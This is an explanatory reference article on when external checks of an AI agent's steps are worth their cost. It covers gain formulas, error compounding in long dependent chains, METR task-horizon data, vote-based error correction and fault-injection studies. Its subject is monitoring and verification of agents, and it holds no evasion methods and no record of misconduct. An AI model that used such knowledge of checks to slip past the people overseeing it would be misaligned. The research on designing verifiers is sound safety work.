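# When checking an AI agent's steps is worth it: task complexity, decision points and dependent steps

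## What an outside check on an agent's step is, and when it pays

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as looking things up, running commands, editing files or sending messages. It reads the result of each action, then acts again until it finishes. Companies use agents to serve customers and repair software. A long task can take dozens of actions, and any of them can be wrong, so developers often have something outside the agent (a program, a second model or a person) check the actions while the task is still running.

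Such checks take time and money, and they sometimes stop an agent that was doing fine. On some tasks they save attempts that would otherwise have failed, while on others they do nothing or make matters worse. Much of the difference comes from the task: how its steps depend on each other, how clear each choice is, how much harm an error does, and whether anyone can tell a right step from a wrong one.

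### The agent loop, with a flight to rebook

Most agents run a language model in some version of the loop that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes. At each turn, the model reads everything so far, writes a thought, and issues an action. The environment (such as a database, a website or a command line) returns an observation, which the software adds to the text the model reads next. Only the action can change anything outside that text. A *step* is one action together with the observation it brings back, and a *trajectory* is all the steps of one attempt at a task, in order.

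Take an airline's customer-service agent. At three in the afternoon a traveller writes that she wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles, on the same day as before, and that if the airline can't change her ticket the agent should cancel it and book a new one. The airline's written policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets and allows their cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. A good trajectory might run like this:

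1. The agent looks up the reservation. It is a basic economy ticket, and she bought it at six the evening before.
2. It searches for flights to San Francisco on that day and finds two with free seats.
3. It asks her which of the two she wants.
4. It cancels the old reservation, 21 hours after the booking, which the policy permits.
5. It books the flight she chose.
6. It tells her that she has a new ticket.

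The first two steps only gather information. Steps 4 and 5 are *state-changing actions*, because they alter the airline's records. Step 5 needs the flight number from step 2, which makes the two steps *dependent*. After step 2 the agent reaches a *decision point*, where asking the traveller and taking the earlier flight without asking both look plausible.

The agent can get this wrong in many ways. It may try to change the ticket against the policy. It may see yesterday's date on the booking, conclude that the 24 hours are over, and refuse. Or it may cancel before searching, and if the San Francisco flights are full, she has no flight.

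Afoud and Wu (2026) point out in *VReAct* that in the plain loop, a single model picks the strategy, chooses each action, formats it, and decides whether the result is good enough, and no component outside the loop can reject what it produces. An *external verifier* is a program, model or person, other than the acting agent, that judges whether a step is right. Afoud and Wu also require the verdict to be binding, so that the software around the agent enforces a rejection instead of passing it on as advice. A model that rereads its own work inside the loop doesn't meet their requirements. They accept a fresh call to the same model with restricted input, but would prefer a separate model.

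### Before the action, after it, or at the end

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, sorts checks by whether they happen before, during or after execution. A check during execution, or runtime check, can come just before an action takes effect or just after. A verifier that checks the cancellation before it goes through has the reservation, the policy and the proposed command, but not the result. A verifier that checks afterwards also has the result, but by then the old seat may be gone.

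The best argument for checking an action before running it is that some errors go unreported. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) distinguishes actions that fail cleanly from actions that fail silently. A command with an option that the installed program doesn't support returns an error message, which the agent can read before trying again. An instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file that has since shifted by one line overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. In Althoubi's tests on 640 code edits, a one-line shift made edits by line number corrupt 99.1% of files without any error. Edits that had to match the quoted old text exactly and in only one place never changed the wrong part of the file. When the text didn't match, they failed and returned a signal the agent could act on.

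A safeguard triggered only by an error message won't catch the line-number edit, and neither will a test suite that doesn't cover the damaged lines. A check before the action will sometimes block a valid action, but the agent can recover from that. This reasoning seems right for cancellations, payments and overwritten files. It is much weaker for a search query, which takes almost no effort to repeat and is easier to judge once the results are in.

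Checks at the end of a task take the least work, since the checker makes only one judgement per task and can see the whole trajectory. But they come too late to help a traveller whose seat has already gone to someone else. *Sherlock* (2025), a study of multi-stage agent workflows, notes that verifying only the final stage gives up the chance to correct errors early, while overhead accumulates if every stage is verified.

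Researchers also use end-of-task checks to score agents, and two benchmarks that do this recur in work on step verification. In τ-bench, a simulated customer talks to an agent that has an airline's or a shop's tools and a written policy to follow, much as in the flight example. The scoring program compares the final state of the database with a target state, which avoids subjective judgement, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). According to the leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults in their grading or wording. A successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecom setting in which the customer can also call tools, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes.

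SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real software. The agent gets a code repository and a GitHub issue describing a bug or request, and must change the code to resolve it. Dataconomy (2024) describes the two kinds of tests that decide the score. Some check that the change fixes the problem, and others check that everything that worked before still works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced the set of 500 tasks, which human reviewers had screened for clear descriptions and correct tests, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

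Scoring scripts of this sort have access to information that the agent lacks. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls them oracle verifiers. Strictly, an *oracle verifier* is always right, and experimenters use it to find the most that checking could gain. Real scripts only come close to this, and Andrade and colleagues had to repair several in one web-browsing benchmark before they could trust them.

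### Program, model or person

A program can check anything that a rule can decide. A few lines of code can subtract the booking time from the current time and block the cancellation once 24 hours have passed, and they will give the same answer every time. Afoud and Wu call such a check a *gate*. They warn that a repeatable check isn't necessarily correct. A gate passes every error that its rule doesn't cover. If the traveller has two recent bookings and the agent cancels the wrong one, the 24-hour gate will allow the cancellation.

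No simple rule can settle whether a traveler actually agreed to a later flight, but a model can serve as a *judge*. *E-valuator* (2025) lists two common kinds: general language models that write a score after each step, and process-reward models, which developers train to predict whether each step is correct. Both can handle vague questions, but both can be wrong, and Andrade and colleagues found that many models tend to approve too much. A person can check the hardest cases, but nobody can audit every action of a fast agent.

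A check in code takes microseconds, while a model judge takes seconds and uses tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge), according to *Not Self-Decidable* (2026). *Sherlock* measured the effect of adding a single verifier to a single output and found up to 28.9 times the latency and 53.2 times the cost of running without one. Those are worst cases among several designs, some of which involve rounds of feedback, so they are weak evidence about a short yes-or-no judge.

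*NOMOS* (2026) gives a fairly direct comparison of two outside checks on an agent doing airline customer-service tasks. The first was a program gate that a model compiled from the written policy, using 40 model calls in advance and none afterwards. The second was a model verifier that read the dialogue before every state-changing decision, which took 347 calls over 250 simulated conversations and 74% more time. The agent completed 47.6% of tasks with the gate and 47.2% with the verifier. It succeeded in all five attempts at 32.0% of tasks with the gate and 38.0% with the verifier, but this difference was not statistically significant. With a weaker, locally run model as the verifier, the 38.0% fell to 16.0%.

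Afoud and Wu's pilot suggests the same. Gates made eight of the nine corrections they observed, at no running cost, and a model judge made the other. But the pilot consisted of 47 runs of one small model, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that they can't separate the gates' effect from that of some simple loop controls they added at the same time.

Programs are not the right choice everywhere. *Not Self-Decidable* gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can count the days, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. A team that uses code to decide this anyway will repeatedly miss violations without noticing, in every agent that runs the rule. Using a model to count the days only wastes one call each time.

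### The gain from one check

You can estimate whether a check on a single step is worth making from seven quantities. The costs can be in any unit, as long as they all use the same one. The example below uses the cost of one check as the unit.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| ε | step error rate: the probability that the step is wrong | 0.10, later 0.02 |
| d | detection rate: the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags | 0.8 |
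| f | false-alarm rate: the share of correct steps that the verifier flags | 0.1 |
| r | repair rate: the share of rightly flagged steps that the agent then puts right | 0.6 |
| L | loss from an error that nobody corrects | 100 |
| k | cost of one false alarm: the time and calls spent reconsidering a correct step | 5 |
| c | cost of the check itself | 1 |

A check saves the loss L only if three things happen together: the step is wrong (probability ε), the verifier flags it (d), and the agent repairs it (r). On average, then, the check saves ε·d·r·L. On the other side, the step is correct with probability 1 − ε, the verifier flags it anyway with probability f, and each such alarm costs k. The price c falls due every time. So:

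expected gain = ε·d·r·L − (1 − ε)·f·k − c

With the values in the table and ε = 0.10, that comes to 4.80 − 0.45 − 1.00 = +3.35 per check. In 1,000 steps, for example, 100 are wrong. The verifier flags 80 of these and the agent repairs 48, which saves 4,800. The verifier also raises 90 false alarms among the 900 correct steps, which cost 450, and the checks cost 1,000. The net saving is 3,350, or 3.35 per check.

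If the agent improves until only one step in fifty is wrong and everything else stays the same, the first term drops to 0.96. Subtracting 0.49 for false alarms and 1 for the check itself leaves a gain of −0.53. The verifier is as good as before, but it has far fewer errors to find, while false alarms continue and every check still subtracts the same amount. With these values, checking breaks even at an error rate of about 3.1%. Even an oracle verifier, with d = 1 and f = 0, would gain only 0.20 per check at ε = 0.02, because the agent still repairs just 60% of what the verifier flags.

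The formula is this reference's own simplification. The closest published rule comes from Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*. They model a chain of agents that hand work to one another, where a check is worthwhile if its price is no more than λ·μ·(1 − g)·ρ. Here λ is the penalty for corrupted work, μ the probability that the input arrives already corrupted, g the probability that the agent spoils the work itself, and ρ the share of corrupted inputs that the check catches. Like the formula, this rule weighs price against loss, error probability and catch rate. But their model has no false alarms (f = 0) and assumes that every caught error is corrected (r = 1). Its checks also catch only inherited errors, so even a perfect check does little for an agent that mostly makes new mistakes. Anand and Singh tested the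 rule on simulated numbers and make no claims about deployed systems.

The formula above also shows how large the loss from an error must be before checking is worthwhile. This break-even L is (c + (1 − ε)·f·k) / (ε·d·r), which is about 30 at an error rate of 10% and about 155 at 2%. The check that wasn't worthwhile for the better agent at a loss of 100 per error would therefore be worthwhile at a loss of 200. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) uses a break-even loss in the same way for the whole software layer around an agent, where the loss comes from work that wrongly passes as complete.

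### Which property of the task sits behind each quantity

The error rate ε depends on the agent and on how ambiguous the step is. A check has more to catch when the agent chooses between two flights for a traveller who has named no preference than when it looks up a reservation, which can sensibly be done in only one way. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check scholarly citations, concludes that model verifiers are worth using in a narrow range of settings, where errors are common or where people later weed out the false alarms. The numbers above show why. About 47% of the verifier's flags point to a real error at ε = 0.10, but only 14% do at ε = 0.02, and the other 86% are false alarms that someone still has to deal with.

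L depends on what the action does and whether anyone can undo it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a shipping address on file that is sixty days old and has a recorded confidence of 0.72. The agent is about to send either routine printed documents or a valuable item. The address is equally doubtful in both cases, so a score based only on how reliable it seems would be the same for both shipments. But for the documents, a fresh check would be more trouble than a mistake, while the valuable item warrants confirming the address first.

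L also depends on the length of the task. If the agent pulls up the wrong reservation in step 1, every later step inherits the error, whereas a clumsy closing message affects no later step. A mistake does more damage when more steps build on its result, and this is separate from the way small error rates compound over a long chain.

Whether a rule can settle correctness affects d, f and c. Althoubi's program for checking shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) caught 95.8% of invalid commands (d), wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones (f) and took about 2.5 milliseconds per command (c). A simpler version, which tested only whether the command was well formed and whether the program it called existed, caught half of the invalid commands and raised no false alarms.

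With r, L and k as before and c practically zero, the formula gives a gain per check of 0.66 for the full program and 0.60 for the stripped-down one at an error rate of 2%. At 0.5%, the full program loses 0.21 per check because its false alarms now outweigh its catches, while the stripped-down one still gains 0.15. If c is zero and a check raises no false alarms, it can't produce a net loss. The exact figures are only a rough guide, because Althoubi made the invalid commands by altering valid ones in four ways, in equal numbers, and real agents will err in other proportions. The program also judges only whether a command can run as written, not whether it was the right command.

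The repair rate r depends on whether the agent has a better action available. After a gate rejects a forbidden ticket change, the agent can cancel and rebook. If the policy forbade that too, even a perfectly accurate rejection would not get the traveller to San Francisco. Wang and colleagues prove that if the agent will take the same action whatever the result of the check, the check's expected value is exactly minus its cost, however much uncertainty it removes. In the formula, this is the case r = 0.

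The remaining term, k, grows with the amount of work a false alarm sets off. It is small if the agent only confirms a date, but if the agent throws away a correct plan and starts again, k can be many times what the check itself uses. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) count verification as a resource the agent uses, along with model calls and memory, and include the retries that an imperfect verifier causes. The frequency of false alarms also matters. *E-valuator* defines the false-alarm rate over whole trajectories, as the probability of flagging a successful one, while f here refers to single steps. The difference is large. If false alarms are independent across steps, a verifier with f = 0.1 will interrupt 88% of flawless twenty-step trajectories at least once.

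These quantities vary from step to step within a task, so an average over the task can mislead. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that a coding agent resolved 76.6% of its tasks with checks on only the 4% of steps in the closing phase. Checking every fifth step, or 21% of steps, gave a similar rate of 75.0%.

### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, the gain from a check grows without limit as L grows, but the formula leaves out the agent's option to decline to act. Wang and colleagues include that option, with a fixed loss for declining. Under their formulas, an agent with a fallible verifier should decline without checking when the stakes are very high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the stored address is wrong, the verifier is right 90% of the time, and declining means a loss of 10. Checking can then be worthwhile only if the loss from a wrong shipment is between 20 and 820. Below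 20, the agent should ship even after a bad report. Above 820, it should decline even after a good one, because the expected loss from shipping is still greater than 10.

A false alarm can also lead an agent to replace a correct step with a wrong one. The formula leaves out this harm, because it assumes that the agent wastes some effort and then carries on with its correct step. If one false alarm in twenty leads to a new error, and that error causes a loss of 100, then k doubles from 5 to 10, and the loss per check at ε = 0.02 grows from 0.53 to 1.02.

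Assuming a single detection rate is also optimistic, because a verifier built on the same model as the agent is likely to miss the errors the agent is prone to. Anand and Singh exclude this dependence from their model and say their results don't automatically carry over to such cases.

The formula's largest omission is that errors interact. If a trajectory contains two mistakes and either one would make the task fail, repairing only one has no benefit, so adding up the formula over all steps overstates the value of checking. The sum can also understate it, because an early repair can keep later steps from going wrong. Anand and Singh's simple rule has the same difficulty. It holds only for a fixed probability that the input arrives corrupted, but in a chain where every agent's work passes through the same kind of check, that probability depends on how good the checking is.

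## Long chains of dependent steps

In the flight example, the rebooking fails if any one of several steps goes wrong and nobody notices. If n steps must all be right, each goes wrong with probability ε, and the errors are statistically independent, then the agent succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^n.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find how long a task an agent can manage. They write p for step accuracy (1 − ε) and s for the success rate that someone requires. Solving p^H = s for the length H gives:

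H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right can complete tasks of about 69 steps if it must succeed 50% of the time, but only about 22 steps if it must succeed 80% of the time. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles both lengths, though the gain looks trivial on a short test. The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration and then test it.

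With runtime checks, the agent repairs a share d·r of its wrong steps, so the step error rate falls from ε to ε(1 − d·r). With ε = 0.01 and d·r = 0.8, one step in 500 stays wrong instead of one in 100. The length the agent can manage grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − d·r), which is five here, whatever success rate someone requires. The success rate on a task of fixed length changes much less evenly:

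| Dependent steps | Success without checks | Success with checks | Gain in percentage points | Gain per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% | 8 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 60% | 90% | 30 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 13% | 67% | 54 | 0.27 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 37% | 36 | 0.07 |
| 2,000 | almost 0% | 2% | 2 | 0.001 |

### Where the gain peaks

The gain is the difference between two shrinking powers, (1 − ε′)^n − (1 − ε)^n, where ε′ = ε(1 − d·r) is the error rate with checks. It peaks where both powers fall equally fast. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero and using ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ε for small error rates gives:

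n* ≈ ln(1 / (1 − d·r)) / (ε·d·r)

For the values in the table, that is ln(5)/0.008, or about 200 steps. At that length, an unchecked attempt contains two errors on average and a checked one 0.4, so checks often turn a failure into a success. At 10 steps, nine attempts in ten would succeed without checks. At 2,000 steps, even a checked attempt contains four errors on average, and any one of them makes it fail.

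The peak gain depends almost entirely on d·r. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors reaches its peak at about 2,000 steps, and the gain there is still about 54 points. On a 200-step task, the same checks would add only 14 points, because the better agent already succeeds 82% of the time. A benchmark of fixed length can therefore show a large benefit from checking one model and a small benefit from checking its successor, even with the same verifier. With the weaker d = 0.8 and r = 0.6 of the earlier example, the peak gain is only 24 points.

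Short tasks gain little in total from checking, but they need few checks, and the gain per check is highest for the shortest tasks (last column). If each check costs a thousandth of a finished task's value, checking every step pays for itself in tasks of up to about 420 steps and loses money in longer ones.

These calculations ignore false alarms, which can greatly reduce success in a long chain. With the earlier figures, where the verifier flags 10% of correct steps and 5% of those false alarms cause a new error, the error rate per step with checks rises from 0.2% to 0.7%, and success at 200 steps falls from 67% to 25%. If more than about 8% of false alarms cause new errors, checking makes tasks of any length less likely to succeed.

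### Whether errors are independent

To test whether step accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs hardly any planning or knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

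They ran seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its attempts. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce the same result, so this alone doesn't refute the formula. But the accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. The first turn is easier than the rest because adding a number to zero takes only a lookup, which explains part of the contrast between it and later turns.

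The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, which points to an effect of length. This drop was smaller in larger models, and three models with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even in those three, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to continue a text full of errors with more errors.

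The Qwen3 models did not have this problem in thinking mode, where they act as reasoning models and write out their reasoning before they answer. They were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. This may be because reinforcement learning has trained them to get the task right, or because the software removes their old reasoning from the conversation, so they work through each turn from scratch. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not fix the problem. The best agents now run on reasoning models, so self-conditioning may be a smaller problem than it was in 2025, but this result covers only one family of models and one arithmetic task.

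The effect also seems to occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimate that agents kept building on or repeating their own mistakes in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores). They made these judgements by hand, and an agent can also repeat itself because it can't find a better option.

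Self-conditioning doesn't change the success rate of an unchecked agent that must get every step right, because the task has already failed by the time there is an error to condition on. The effect matters on tasks that can succeed despite some errors, and it could matter for checked agents. If a rejected attempt stays in the conversation after the agent has repaired it, it may make later steps less accurate. Checking would then lengthen the chains the agent can complete by less than the factor 1/(1 − d·r). Sinha and colleagues did not test this, since they did not follow their artificial errors with corrections. They did find that non-reasoning models lasted longer when given only the most recent turns, so deleting rejected attempts from the conversation may help.

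However, Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that success fell faster with length when the agent saw a shortened history. The two results probably differ because the latest answer in the running-total task contains everything the model needs, whereas Mittal's agents seem to have lost earlier working that they still relied on.

Mittal ran nine models, most of them from 2024, on four artificial tasks of up to 32 dependent steps. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the formula (1 − ε)^n, which assumes the same error rate ε at each of n steps, fitted the decline in success better than a straight line or a sudden drop. Yet within long attempts, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Agents rarely recovered from their first mistake, so some later errors may only be consequences of earlier ones.

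The formula's prediction was far too high on one of Mittal's tasks, in which the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links and could find each node only by inspecting the one before it. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of attempts at 8 steps. A constant error rate would imply 76% at 16 steps, but the actual rate was 13%. All the success rates on this task are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only about fifteen attempts at each length, but such a large gap is hard to attribute to chance.

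In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) conclude that independent compounding is a useful baseline for comparison but not a confirmed law. The results they survey look bimodal, with runs tending either to go well or to derail completely. Their main example is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a very long time. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs with a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These meltdowns showed no clear connection with how full the model's context was.

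One benchmark is weak evidence for a general claim, but a bimodal pattern would greatly change the value of checking. If one run in five derails and the others contain no serious errors, checks can add at most 20 percentage points to the success rate, however long the task is. Nearly all of that gain would have to come from catching derailments as they start.

### Tasks of equal length that are not equally hard

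METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. On its original set of tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 27 minutes. We can use these two figures for a simple test of whether the error rate is constant.

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Every agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling a task's length would square the probability of success. The length an agent can manage at 80% success should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times its length at 50%. For Claude Opus 4.5, this predicts an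 80% length of about 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure. Earlier models also fell short of the prediction. A constant failure rate implies that the 50% length is 3.1 times the 80% length, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found ratios of four to six for those models, and the ratio for Opus 4.5 is nearly 11.

The agent fails on short tasks more often than its success on long ones would suggest. One interpretation is that the risk of failure is highest early in a task and falls once the agent has got through the first part. Ord adopted this view in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up his earlier hypothesis.

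Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves can't support that conclusion, because tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 25 minutes on the 35% of tasks that are hard for it and 12.5 hours on the other 65%. Its chance of failure per minute would be constant within each task, but it would still succeed on 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, matching METR's estimates. Hard tasks lower the success rate at 27 minutes, while at nearly five hours almost all the successes come from easy tasks. Zhao shows that METR's type of curve is also compatible with a failure rate that rises within each task.

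Running the same task several times can help distinguish these explanations. If tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, repeated attempts at the same task will tend to have the same result, whereas if they are equally hard, the result of one attempt would not help predict the next. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. This is good evidence that tasks of equal length differ a lot in difficulty.

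Zhao then used the agreement between runs to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task. No model showed clear evidence of a declining rate. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the estimates suggested a rising rate, which is what would happen if errors build on each other. The newer data are less clear. None of ten strong models showed a rising rate when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length came from timing people. Even a rising rate could just mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human working time. METR's data can't show which explanation is right, because they never include the same task at different lengths.

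Differences in difficulty also reduce what checking can achieve. If checks remove 80% of errors, every half-life becomes five times longer. For the same tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, this would raise success from 50% to 87% if all the tasks were equally hard. With the mixture of easy and hard tasks, success rises only to 69%, because many easy tasks would have succeeded anyway and most of the hard ones still fail. An estimate based on the average success rate alone could therefore be about twice the actual gain.

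### A million steps with voting instead of a verifier

A very different kind of error correction has handled a million steps, far more than the 2,000 that look almost hopeless in the table above. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves disks one at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

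Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to the model for each move. The call contains the strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the new positions. The software draws several replies for the same move until one answer has k more votes than any other. It then passes the winning positions to the next call. If each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability:

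1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one wrong move in a million, and the model solves the whole puzzle about a third of the time. A lead of four votes raises this to 99%. Each extra vote in the lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, whereas a verifier with d·r = 0.8 gives a single fivefold reduction. Even if a model makes only one error in a thousand moves, an outside verifier would need d·r = 0.99995 to give it a 95% chance of solving the puzzle.

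Meyerson and colleagues first measured the model's error rate on a random sample of moves and then chose a lead of three votes. The system solved the puzzle without an error, using at least three calls for every move. The number of calls per move grows slowly as tasks get longer, because the necessary lead increases only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Voting on longer stretches of moves would take far more calls, because whole sequences rarely match.

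Voting works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one, and errors must not cluster on the same steps. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, two independent runs never made a mistake on the same move. In the full run, errors recurred on some moves more often than chance would explain, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduces this problem by discarding replies that are too long or in the wrong format, because such replies often came from confused reasoning. So it does include a simple program check, but only of a reply's form.

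The puzzle also suits the method unusually well. The prompt contains a complete strategy, the next move depends only on the current positions, and software can immediately check whether two answers are the same. An airline agent, by contrast, has to remember what the traveller said, and two messages with different wording may mean the same thing. It could still use voting to decide on a proposed cancellation, as long as the vote ends before the cancellation goes through. In other settings, voting may help little. When Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting on their running-total task, it improved one Gemma3 model only slightly.

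### The no-recovery bottleneck

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, show how splitting a task into isolated steps can fail. They used a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, with n red and n blue pieces on a single row of 2n + 1 cells. The pieces have to swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, each call to the model covers one move, and the prompt explains the strategy. The failure comes about like this:

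1. The model receives the current board and nothing else about the game so far.
2. It picks a sensible move but writes the new board incorrectly. OpenAI's o4-mini, for instance, tends to leave out a piece when many pieces of the same colour stand in a row.
3. The next call receives this wrong board as its starting point. The earlier boards are gone, so the model has nothing to compare it with, and every later move builds on the mistake.
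4. Voting would help if different attempts went wrong at different places. But on a few hard steps the model is wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way, so the wrong answer wins the vote.
5. Since every step must be right, one such step is enough to make the whole task fail, however good the model is at the others.

Pushkin and Abbé call this the *no-recovery bottleneck*. With voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with n = 11, which take 143 moves. It solved only 16% of those with n = 12, which take 168 moves, compared with the roughly 72% expected if errors were spread evenly. It solved none with n = 13. The average step error rate can't be used to predict this drop, because nearly all the steps are still easy. In Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every step they examined, which helps explain why voting works so well there.

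The proposed remedy, LEAD, restores some context only where the model seems to need it. The software first samples several independent answers to the current step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, it has the model play eight moves ahead from both the current board and the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made. Each remaining sequence counts as a vote on the current move, and the software accepts an answer once it leads by three votes.

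Starting earlier can make a hard step much easier. On one step of a puzzle with n = 15, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% when it started two steps earlier. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 56% of puzzles with n = 12 and 76% with n = 13. At n = 13, this took nearly five times as many tokens as voting alone. If all the first answers share the same mistake, LEAD doesn't look ahead and misses it. For GPT-5.2 at n = 17, Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first answers to 70 to keep this from happening too often.

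They also found that different models have trouble with mostly different steps. A second model may therefore catch errors that the first makes every time, while more votes from the first model would only confirm them.

Voting works only if the right answer is the agent's most common one, but an outside verifier can help even if the right answer turns up only occasionally. If a model gets a hard step right one time in five and otherwise always makes the same mistake, more votes make that mistake more likely to win. But if a perfect verifier checks each reply and the model gets up to ten tries, it will get past that step 89% of the time. A program that counted the cells on the board would be enough to catch o4-mini's missing pieces. Pushkin and Abbé allowed no outside tools because they wanted to study what the models could do on their own.

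## Which steps do the most damage when they go wrong

In the formulas for long chains, all steps are alike and any uncorrected error ruins the task. In many real tasks, however, a later step may correct an earlier mistake, or the mistake may never affect the result. A team that can run only a few checks therefore needs to know which errors are likely to go uncorrected and affect the result.

### Breaking one step on purpose

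*Fault injection* directly tests how much damage a faulty step does. Researchers break one step deliberately, let the rest of the task run, and see how much worse the result gets. *Sherlock*, a system from Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin, does this with workflows that a planning model has drawn up in advance. Each workflow is a graph in which every node is a subtask for one call to a language model, sometimes with tools, and every arrow passes one node's output to another node that needs it.

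The researchers measure a node's vulnerability like this:

1. They run the whole workflow normally and score the final answer.
2. They introduce a fault at one node. It can be a changed instruction, the loss of some or all of the text from earlier nodes, or a wrong output in place of the real one.
3. They rerun everything downstream of that node and score the new final answer.
4. They repeat this with other faults and average the changes in accuracy.

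Wrong outputs make up 52.7% of the faults, changed instructions 28.6% and lost text 18.7%. These shares come from an earlier analysis of how multi-agent systems fail in practice. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero so that they wouldn't mistake random variation for the effect of a fault.

They did this on more than 100 graphs for instruction-following, maths and coding tasks, and collected over 15,000 traces. Faults at the final node did the most damage, followed by faults at the first node, while faults in the middle did the least. Nodes that combine the outputs of many others were more vulnerable. The number of nodes that use a node's output made little or no difference, which is surprising, since an error in a widely used output can affect a lot of later work. *Sherlock* suggests that faults in the middle do less damage because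 later nodes often correct them. A misread instruction at the first node can cause errors in every later node, and no node comes after the final one to correct its faults.

Part of the final node's lead comes from the method, though. More than half of the injected faults replace a node's output with a wrong one, and the final node's output is the answer the researchers score. This doesn't affect the comparison between first and middle nodes.

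Where a check should go also depends on how often each node makes an error (ε). Vulnerability measures only the loss once an error has happened (L in the earlier formula). *Sherlock* describes its vulnerable nodes as error-prone, but its experiment can't show this, because the researchers chose how often faults occurred. Suppose an error at the final node lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points and happens 2% of the time, while an error at a middle node lowers it by 20 points and happens 10% of the time. The expected loss is then 2.0 points at the middle node and 1.2 at the final node, so the middle node should get the check if the verifier is equally good at both.

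*SSCBench* (2026), a benchmark for whether fault-injection tests are sound evidence about agents, has stricter rules. It injects a fault only if the same agent has already solved the task without it, and its main analysis leaves out runs in which the agent never used the faulty information. Without that last condition, an undamaged final answer could mean that a later node corrected the fault or that it didn't use the faulty output. *Sherlock*'s vulnerability score averages over both cases, so it is suitable for deciding where to put checks but doesn't prove that later nodes correct faults.

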